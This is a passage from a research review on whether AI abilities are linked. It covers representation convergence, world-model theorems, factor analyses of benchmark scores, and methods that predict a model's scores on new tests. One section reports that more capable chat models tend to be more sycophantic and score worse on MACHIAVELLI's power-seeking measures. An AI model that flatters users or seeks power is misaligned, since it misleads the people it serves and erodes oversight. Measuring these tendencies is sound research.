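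Later work has weakened the case. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can look more alike by chance. Representing each item with a longer list of numbers inflates many measures of similarity, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched across networks. After they corrected for it, the overall convergence largely disappeared, although networks still agreed on which items are neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only when researchers compare nearest neighbours.

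Even strong convergence between models would not show that the abilities inside one model depend on each other. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems trained to do many tasks. They accept that programs for predicting protein structures and for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common, and that shortcuts may suit a special purpose better than an accurate representation of reality. Both points could encourage developers of narrow AI.

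### World models

Here, a world model predicts what each action will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain one. They do this by recovering the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. An agent succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than 60 times. A competent agent presses red. If we change 60 to 80, it presses green. By finding the threshold where it switches, we learn that the probability is about 70% without looking inside the agent. Predicting the world thus reduces to achieving goals in it, because we can get the predictions from the agent's choices.

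The estimate of a probability *P* has an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. So an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model.

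The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions and shows that a less general agent is enough. But the theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

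An agent with an accurate world model can in principle plan for any goal in that world. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could give a system enough knowledge for all the others, which might explain why abilities appear that nobody trained. This is perhaps the closest thing to a proof of task reducibility theory, but it has a severe overhead problem. The rules of chess are a perfect world model of chess, yet knowing them doesn't make anyone a good player. The theorem also proves only that the agent contains a world model, not that it uses the model to plan.

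The world model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. A program that could bring about any chess position on request would contain a model of chess but might contain no model of chemistry. The theorem supports a link between biology and hacking only if an agent has to be competent in an environment that includes both.

### Common prerequisites and developers' choices

Two abilities may correlate because both need a third. Answering legal questions and repairing software both involve reading long documents accurately. A model that misreads 40% of documents can score about 60% at most on either task, unless it guesses well. A prerequisite therefore limits the maximum score, unlike a reduction, which sets a minimum. As reading improves, both scores can rise, even if learning law never helps a model repair software. Once all the models read almost perfectly, reading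 no longer explains why some do better than others.

 

Correlation may also come from developers improving everything at once. Huh and colleagues mention a related cause of convergence, which is that AI researchers share preferences, such as wanting systems that reason like people, and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. If choices like these explain the correlation, it should shrink when we compare models of the same size and date, and a developer who makes different choices should get a different mix of abilities.

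### Predictions side by side

Several of these mechanisms may operate at once. All can produce positive correlations, but their effects differ more when a developer trains or removes one ability.

| Mechanism | Correlation across models | Timing as models grow | Transfer from training | Removing one ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reduces to B | Positive but lopsided: no model is good at B and bad at A | A appears with B or before it | From B to A | Removing A fails while B and the conversion remain |
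| A and B reduce cheaply to each other | Close to 1 | Together | Both ways | Both abilities go, or neither |
| One core of general reasoning | High on tasks that need new reasoning | Together, though skills may lag behind the core | To almost everything | Fails, because the system develops the ability again |
| Shared representations | Positive, mainly among models trained on many tasks | Gradual improvement together | To tasks that use the same representation | Damages related abilities |
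| World models | Positive for goals in the same environment | Together, as the world model becomes accurate | To other goals in that environment, if planning is affordable | Difficult while the world model remains |
| Common prerequisites | Positive until every model has the prerequisite | Neither ability appears before the prerequisite | From the prerequisite to both abilities | Works, unless it damages the prerequisite |
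| Developers improving everything at once | Positive, but weaker among models of the same size and date | Depends on what developers train | None expected | Works |

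## How strongly do benchmark scores move together across models?

Benchmark scores move together fairly strongly across language models. Two benchmarks typically correlate at about 0.7, and in most studies a single factor or component accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the variance. The share is only 39% for a set of tasks borrowed from psychology laboratories. These figures depend on the tests, the models and how researchers count factors.

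The simplest evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, had a median of 0.79. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68. (One passage on Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures and another counts 17 benchmarks, but Epoch AI's newsletter gives the numbers used here.)

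If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that when one of two randomly chosen models does better on one benchmark, it also does better on the other about 80% of the time. At 0.68 this happens about 75% of the time, and with unrelated benchmarks it would happen 50% of the time. So a model's lead in mathematics predicts a lead in coding nearly as well as it predicts a lead on another mathematics benchmark, though the model that is ahead in mathematics is behind in coding about a quarter of the time.

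### One factor or several?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included GPT-3 and its relatives. Correlations between task scores were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

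The three factors fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar grouping. The factors' names also only loosely describe the benchmarks in them. For example, the reasoning factor includes a benchmark for spotting toxic comments, which Burnell and colleagues had classified as comprehension before the analysis.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac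 found only one narrower ability beneath the general factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading, although they had expected four.

Recent data show an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. It used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data of the same size. One factor remained, and it explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so if the factor explains the correlations, any two of the benchmarks correlate at about 0.58 (0.76 × 0.76) or more.

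In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of AI abilities. They used the answers that over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard gave to individual questions in six benchmarks. A structure with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, fitted the correlations worst. A single general factor fitted better but was worse at predicting held-back answers. Hardy and colleagues preferred a combination, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark. However, every structure underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks are related.

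A strong general factor can coexist with trade-offs between abilities. After controlling for the general factor, Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on an instruction-following benchmark and worse on MuSR, a benchmark of informal reasoning.

Other researchers have found many more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and identified eight skills, such as understanding long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. One skill links a summarisation benchmark to a mathematics benchmark, which Maimon and colleagues explain by saying that both require exactness. The same eight skills appeared when they left out a random 30% of the models, so a few unusual models did not produce the result.

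Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the weakest general dimension, in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 downloadable models text versions of 13 tasks from psychology, such as repeating digits backwards and answering questions about a story character with a false belief. The first component accounted for 39% of the variance. Parallel analysis also kept a second component, but its make-up changed a lot with the choice of model families. In an earlier version, *CogArena* (2026), which used 55 models and computer-generated test items, the first component accounted for about half the variance.

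Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five groups based on human psychology, such as working memory and social reasoning. In the models, tasks from the same group correlated no more strongly than tasks from different groups. For example, two working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in the models. Abilities that correlate in people may therefore correlate weakly or not at all in language models, and the reverse may also be true.

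### Putting the shares on one scale

Studies that find one factor and studies that find several conflict less than they seem to. Researchers often rotate the factors they extract, which divides the same shared variance differently so that each factor relates mainly to a few tests and is easier to name.

Suppose we have two mathematics tests and two language tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.6. The first principal component then explains 75% of the variance, and the second, which separates mathematics from language, explains 15%. Rotating these two components can give a mathematics factor and a language factor that explain 45% each. One researcher could therefore report a dominant general ability, while another could report two equally important skills from the same scores.

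Neither Burnell and colleagues' three factors nor Maimon and colleagues' eight skills are evidence against a general factor. The three factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance after rotation, but they correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. Maimon and colleagues' method requires the factors to be uncorrelated, so it spreads any variance common to all 44 benchmarks across the eight skills.

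A fairer comparison uses the first component before rotation. The earlier formula gives its share of the variance when all the tests correlate equally. When the correlations differ, using their average gives the minimum share, because the formula assumes equal weights, while the first component uses the weights that explain the most variance. For Burnell and colleagues' 27 tests, with an average correlation of 0.56, the minimum is (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 58%.

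The table below also includes Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who calculated a first component for 26 chat models as a step towards studying safety benchmarks. (For 27 base models, which have been through pretraining only, they got 78%.)

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Published share | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, 31% and 17% | at least 58% |
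| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% | at least 75% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 0.68 | 71% | 71% |
| Epoch AI | varies by pair | 15 | 0.73 | none | about 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not given | 75% | at least 75% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | at most 0.34 | 39% | 39% |

On this scale, the studies of ordinary benchmarks are fairly close together, and Hou and colleagues' psychological tasks stand apart.

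Even a general score that explains 75% of the variance leaves more room for uneven abilities than it seems to. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so among models with the same general score, results on a typical benchmark still spread half as widely as they do among all models (√0.25 = 0.5). Some of that remaining variation is noise, but some reflects real differences in what the models can do.

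### Why the shares differ

The choice of tests probably matters most. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, which is almost like counting one test three times. Ilić and Gignac accept that using similar tests may have inflated the general factor, but point out that the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

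Unreliable tests lower the correlations. The lowest in Ilić and Gignac's table, 0.35, is between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same exam, whereas health knowledge and European history correlate at 0.94. Models averaged 33% and 31% on the two mathematics sets, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Most models were probably guessing much of the time, so their scores depended partly on luck, which doesn't carry over from one set of questions to another.

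Something similar happened with one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, in which a model places a high or low bet on whether its answer is right. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. But this doesn't explain the low share, because dropping the task could raise the share to about 42% at most. The variance that the first component captures can't increase, and the total would fall only from 13 to 12.

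How strongly two scores correlate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the task. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, on the same questions, one measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy and another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so across models it mostly tracks accuracy.

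Standard benchmarks may also leave out abilities that don't follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models a version of Raven's matrices, a test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could easily be 0.5, but the result suggests that adding tests of this kind would lower the 75% figure.

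The first component explains a larger share of the variance when the models vary more in general ability. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's general ability and an unrelated test-specific amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If we include models from many years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, and any two tests would correlate at 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Among recent models only, that standard deviation might be 10 points, and the correlation would fall to 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. For the same ten tests, the first component's share would drop from 82% to 55%.

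Benchmark scores tend to move together more when the models tested differ widely in ability. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more between benchmarks. Differences in model size also make scores move together. When Hou and colleagues removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the share of variance explained by their first component fell from 39% to 27%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size.

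Missing scores make the correlations less certain. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI required only that each pair of benchmarks share at least five models. With just five models, two unrelated benchmarks reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. A median over many pairs is less affected by chance than any single correlation, but developers and testers choose which models to run on which benchmarks, and that can bias the whole set of correlations.

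Big leaderboards have fewer gaps but many near-copies. As Hardy and colleagues note, many of the 4,000 entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 independently built models would. The copies may not distort the general factor much, since Ilić and Gignac removed copies at three levels of strictness, leaving 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, and got very similar results each time.

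How many skills researchers report depends partly on their rule for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that account for more variance than a single test does, and also aimed to cover 85% of the total. The first rule is lenient, since completely random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would produce more than a dozen factors that pass it. Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps only factors that account for more variance than random data would produce. The stability checks support the skills Maimon and colleagues found, but their count of eight depends a good deal on the rule they used.

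### Do dangerous abilities follow the general factor?

People who want narrow AI mostly want to leave out dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens. If models that are better at other tasks also tend to be better at these, a model that excels in a chosen field will usually be dangerous too, unless its developer takes steps to prevent it.

Ren and colleagues studied a related problem they call safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They scored each chat model's capability by its position on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, then calculated rank correlations between this score and results on safety benchmarks.

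One of these benchmarks, GPQA, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers use it to study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, but the knowledge it tests would also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.78 with general capability, compared with an average of 0.68 between two ordinary benchmarks. The 0.78 figure is based on only 26 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9.

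One of Ilić and Gignac's tests combined exam questions on computer security, marketing, global facts and miscellaneous topics. Scores on it correlated at 0.98 with scores on a test of medical genetics, clinical knowledge and other health subjects. This fits the general pattern that models which know more about one subject know more about others, but it is weak evidence about computer security because only some of the questions covered it.

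A model could know the textbook answers about hacking and still fail to break into a computer network, which takes a long series of actions and frequent changes of plan. Hacking also depends heavily on programming, and Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between categories suggests that programming skill goes with other abilities. Hacking skill probably follows the general factor too, but these correlations are only indirect evidence for that.

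A model's behavioural tendencies are separate from its capabilities. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer. ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability. But the correlation was −0.67 on a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measure power-seeking and harmful behaviour, the correlation was −0.50.

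Ren and colleagues count these last two as low correlations, because improving capability would not improve the safety score. But a correlation of −0.67 is about as useful for predicting behaviour as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks. Three tests of social bias correlated more weakly with capability, between −0.37 and 0.33.

A benchmark's label is a poor guide to how closely its scores follow general capability. In BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, scores correlated with capability at −0.37 on questions where the text doesn't settle the answer and a biased model falls back on a stereotype. The correlation was 0.77 on the remaining questions, which mostly test reading because the text gives the answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge tend to follow general capability more closely than scores on tests of behaviour, but they advise measuring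 the correlation for each benchmark instead of relying on this distinction.

### Looking for an empty corner

A one-way reduction from task A to task B predicts that no models will be good at B and bad at A. A correlation cannot show this pattern, because the correlation of A with B is the same as the correlation of B with A. Factors and components cannot show it either, because they are calculated from correlations.

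The correlations count against the strongest form of the theory. If every pair of tasks reduced to each other in a single query, and models made full use of this, all the correlations would be close to 1. Noise would lower them only slightly, at least on long tests, since the typical test in Ilić and Gignac's study had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no noise. The median correlation of 0.73 is far below that. The abilities could still be more closely connected than the scores suggest, because a model may lack a way to convert one task into another that a user could supply.

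A one-way reduction doesn't explain the correlations in real data especially well either. In the earlier example with a three-query reduction and evenly spread scores, the correlation was only 0.48. Something else, such as shared prerequisites or developers improving everything at once, probably contributes to the higher correlations in real data.

Testing for an empty corner requires the scores of individual models. Ilić and Gignac drew scatter plots for every pair of their tests, but they used them to show how strong each relationship was and whether it was curved. Someone could reuse such data to look for empty corners, but a corner can be empty just because one test is much easier than the other. The median score in their sample was 82% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and 9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With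 such a large difference in difficulty, there are probably few models that do well on GSM8K and badly on HellaSwag, but this wouldn't show that choosing plausible continuations reduces to school mathematics.

A better test would start with pairs of tasks, A and B, that have a written-out reduction from A to B. A researcher could use each model's score on B to calculate its minimum score on A, count the models that fall below that minimum, and then do the same for pairs that differ just as much in difficulty but have no known reduction. If models fell below the minimum only in the pairs without a known reduction, that would be evidence that models benefit from reductions.

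The sample would also need some specialised models. Otherwise a corner may be empty only because nobody has tried to build a model that would fall there.

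## Can a few numbers predict a model's score on a new test?

A few numbers can often predict a model's score on a new test. Researchers have summarized each language model with between one and eighteen numbers, then predicted results that weren't used to calculate them. These predictions are usually much better than those based on a model's size, but they fail when a model is unusually good or bad at one kind of task. Successful predictions are also better evidence of a common structure than a large first component, which appears even in random sets of positive correlations.

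### Observational scaling

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. To find one, a developer normally trains several models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models instead. The difficulty is that different families of models, such as Llama 2 and StarCoder, get very different results from the same compute. (A family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe.)

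The method has three steps. The first is to extract principal components from ordinary benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues took 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming, among other things. They kept three components and treated them as abilities:

score on benchmark *i* ≈ γ*ᵢ* · *S*

Here *S* is the list of a model's three abilities, γ*ᵢ* is a list of three weights for the benchmark, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and all three captured about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second stresses mathematics and programming, and the third is mostly programming. (Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance, so these shares are not quite comparable with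 the ones in the earlier table.)

The second step relates the abilities to training compute, *C*, within each family *f*:

*S* ≈ θ*_f* × log(*C*) + ν*_f*

The constants θ*_f* and ν*_f* describe how efficiently the family turns compute into abilities. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90% of the variance within each family.

The third step predicts the score on a harder task:

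predicted score = σ(β · *S* + α), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers estimate β and α from models that already have scores on the harder test.

For one of the tasks, unscrambling words, the fitted formula for the Llama 2 family simplifies to σ(2.00 × log₁₀ *C* − 6.11), where *C* is training compute in units of 10²¹ operations. It predicts a score of 9% for the smallest Llama 2 model, which used 84 units, and 44% for the largest, which used 840. For a model from another family, the formula uses its three abilities instead of compute, so it works even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

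### How the forecasts turned out

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The formulas predicted scores well on word unscrambling, questions in Persian and two kinds of arithmetic, and much better than a formula that used compute alone. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers made prediction harder by fitting the formulas to even weaker models and leaving out the school mathematics benchmark.

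The formulas also predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. The predictions were accurate even though the formulas were based only on models that scored more than ten points lower. But the test covered only a few models.

The best evidence comes from forecasts published in May 2024, before the models used to test them existed. By September there were 20 new models to check, including Llama 3.1 405B, and most of the forecasts held up. But predictions for school mathematics were somewhat off when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In a separate test on older models, the predicted curve for transcribing words into phonetic symbols had the wrong shape, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

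All of these forecasts used the strong model's own scores on the ordinary benchmarks. They show that someone who knew GPT-4's scores could have estimated how good an agent it was, but not that anyone could have predicted its abilities before OpenAI trained it.

Forecasts across tasks were most reliable with three numbers, or components, per model. The third component accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the benchmarks, but its weight for three-digit subtraction was 39.6, compared with 6.0 for the first. A component that explains little of the variance across benchmarks can therefore be important for predicting how well a model does on a particular task.

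The formulas are less convincing as explanations. The one for subtraction relies heavily on XWinograd, a multilingual test of whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. It is hard to see why that skill would help with subtraction. Perhaps the test happens to pick out models that had some other advantage.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Observational scaling needs a nearly complete table of scores. But developers stop using benchmarks once models get almost everything right, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have few tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the models. Epoch AI uses their method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

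score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The formula uses one number for each model, its ability, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with ability, and it is steep when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

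Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives GPT-4 a WinoGrande score of 1 / (1 + e^−1.60) = 83%, and OpenAI reported 87.5%. The reported score was probably part of the data used for the fit, so this comparison checks the fit and doesn't test a forecast.

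A forecast for a new benchmark needs results from at least two models. Suppose GPT-4 scores 10% on it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ability of 1.97, scores 30%. Undoing the S-curve with log(score / (1 − score)) gives −2.20 and −0.85.

- The slope is (−0.85 + 2.20) / (1.97 − 1.60) = 3.65.
- The difficulty is 1.97 + 0.85 / 3.65 = 2.20.
- GPT-5 should score σ(3.65 × (2.65 − 2.20)) = 84%.

With so little data, the forecast is fragile. If GPT-4 had scored 13% instead of 10%, the prediction for GPT-5 would drop to 75%. Ho and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks on which no model does well yet.

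Hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest gave a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank models of similar ability. A straight line with flat ends worked as well as the S-curve, so the exact shape doesn't matter much.

Ho and colleagues also tested the index on results outside their data. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. By their formula, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long. The index fits the time horizons this well partly because the range of models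 is wide.

The fit is worse where companies have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower than the index predicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found a second component in similar data and named it "Claudiness". It represents being good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

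### Four abilities instead of one

A version of the index from August 2026 gives each model four abilities and each benchmark four weights. It also sets a minimum score to account for guessing. The original formula has no minimum, so it predicts that a very weak model will score well below 50% on WinoGrande, where guessing at random between two options gives 50%.

The main reason for the change was to put people on the same scale as the models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a single scale can't put people both above and below the same model.

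The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but below individual experts on abstract puzzles.

Four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one did. Some of the improvement probably comes from including people, who differ from the models more than the models differ from each other. The data did not settle what the four abilities were. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones, and even then four of the ten runs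 placed some people and older models differently.

The fourth ability may partly reflect when researchers used the tests, because no model released after mid-2024 had been tested on the benchmarks that most clearly define this ability.

### Adding size and measurement error

Kearns argues that earlier methods each leave something out. Factor analysis ignores the size of the models. Observational scaling ignores measurement error, such as the effect of a test's odd wording, because principal components absorb some of it into the abilities. Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both:

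ability = weight × log(size) + a remainder

adjusted score = loadings × abilities + an error peculiar to the test

A model's size is how many adjustable numbers it has. The adjustment straightens the S-curve and accounts for guessing. Kearns fitted five abilities to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

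The comparison with factor analysis was mixed. Including size improved the scores on two criteria that weigh accuracy against complexity, but the version without size fitted the data slightly better on several other measures.

In ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests share. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%, which Kearns uses as part of the case that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. But including size made almost no difference, because a version with the adjusted scores and without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the adjustment, or because of how the analysis divided the variance among the factors.

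To compare the method with observational scaling, Kearns left out one set of puzzles at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a formula for the missing set to the weakest 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. These are the mean squared errors on the adjusted scale, where lower is better.

| Method | All 19 sets | Without "temporal sequences" |
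|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but one set, about working out when someone was free, accounts for 70% of its average advantage. Kearns reports a *p*-value of 0.64, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. That test treats the two lists of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same puzzles. Pairing the errors gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, which still isn't strong evidence that the structured model is better.

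Both methods use a model's scores on other puzzles to predict its score on a new set, and both do much better than predicting from size alone. This supports the main idea of observational scaling on a far larger sample than the original 77 models. However, all 19 sets are multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, so this is an easier test than predicting something like agent performance.

### Rating the questions

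The methods described so far can't predict anything about a new test until some models have taken it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this limitation in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) by rating the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as attention, reasoning, knowledge of a particular science, or the time a person would need, and an automated system uses them to rate each question.

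Measuring how often an AI model succeeds at each level of each demand then gives a profile of its 18 abilities. A statistical model uses this profile and a new question's ratings to predict whether the AI model will answer correctly. For example, an AI model that usually answers chemistry questions correctly up to level 3 will probably fail one at level 5, even if the question needs little reasoning.

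Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They measured accuracy as the probability that a question the model gets right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, reports an average over the 15 models of 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o was the most predictable, at 0.88 and 0.85. The method beat predictors that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

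The small drop from 0.82 to 0.80 suggests that the ratings describe something that different tasks share. But these figures alone don't show that 18 abilities are necessary. For any one model, the measure depends only on how the predictions rank the questions, so a single accurate rating of difficulty could also do well. The ADeLe Team reports that the other scales improve substantially on task length alone. But it also found that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers check which ones help predict results. The 18 scales may therefore be one of several useful descriptions.

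It is also unclear whether the method predicts better than the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method predicts single answers and the index predicts average scores, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. The ADeLe Team criticises the index because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and both change every few months. This is true, but the effect may be modest. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

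### Can a model with few abilities be uneven?

The ADeLe Team also objects that one can't consistently believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged (very uneven across tasks). Whether this is right depends on what "uneven" means.

Suppose that three models score 90, 92 and 94 on writing essays and 10, 12 and 14 on reading clocks. One number per model fits these scores perfectly, and the first component explains all the variance. Yet every model is much better at writing essays than at reading clocks. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because it uses only the differences between models, and the gap is the same for all three. The ADeLe Team also notes that factor analysis misses any ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. So a model can have more than three abilities even if factor analysis finds only one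 to three factors.

Models can also have different strengths, with one better at coding and another at common sense. A single ability can't produce this pattern if higher ability always means higher scores, because the better model would score higher on every test. Ruan and colleagues list scores for two models that show the pattern: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which was trained specifically on code, and the smallest Llama 2 model, which used about the same amount of compute. DeepSeek-Coder scored 48% on a programming benchmark and Llama 2 scored 13%. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing plausible continuations, DeepSeek-Coder scored 53% and Llama 2 scored 78%.

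Two abilities are enough to explain such a reversal. If one test depends mostly on the first ability and another mostly on the second, different models can score highest. With 15 models and two abilities, tests that weight the abilities differently can produce up to 106 rankings.

Studies differ on how many abilities are needed to describe all the unevenness in models' scores. In Ruan and colleagues' data, three components explain 97% of the variance, so the scores of models with the same three abilities would spread only 17% as widely as those of all models. But they used only eight benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues used 44 and kept eight factors. A single ability leaves much more variance unexplained. The Epoch index, which uses one, explains 71% of the variance on an average benchmark with more than 25 scores, so the scores of models with the same index value would spread 54% as widely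 as those of all models.

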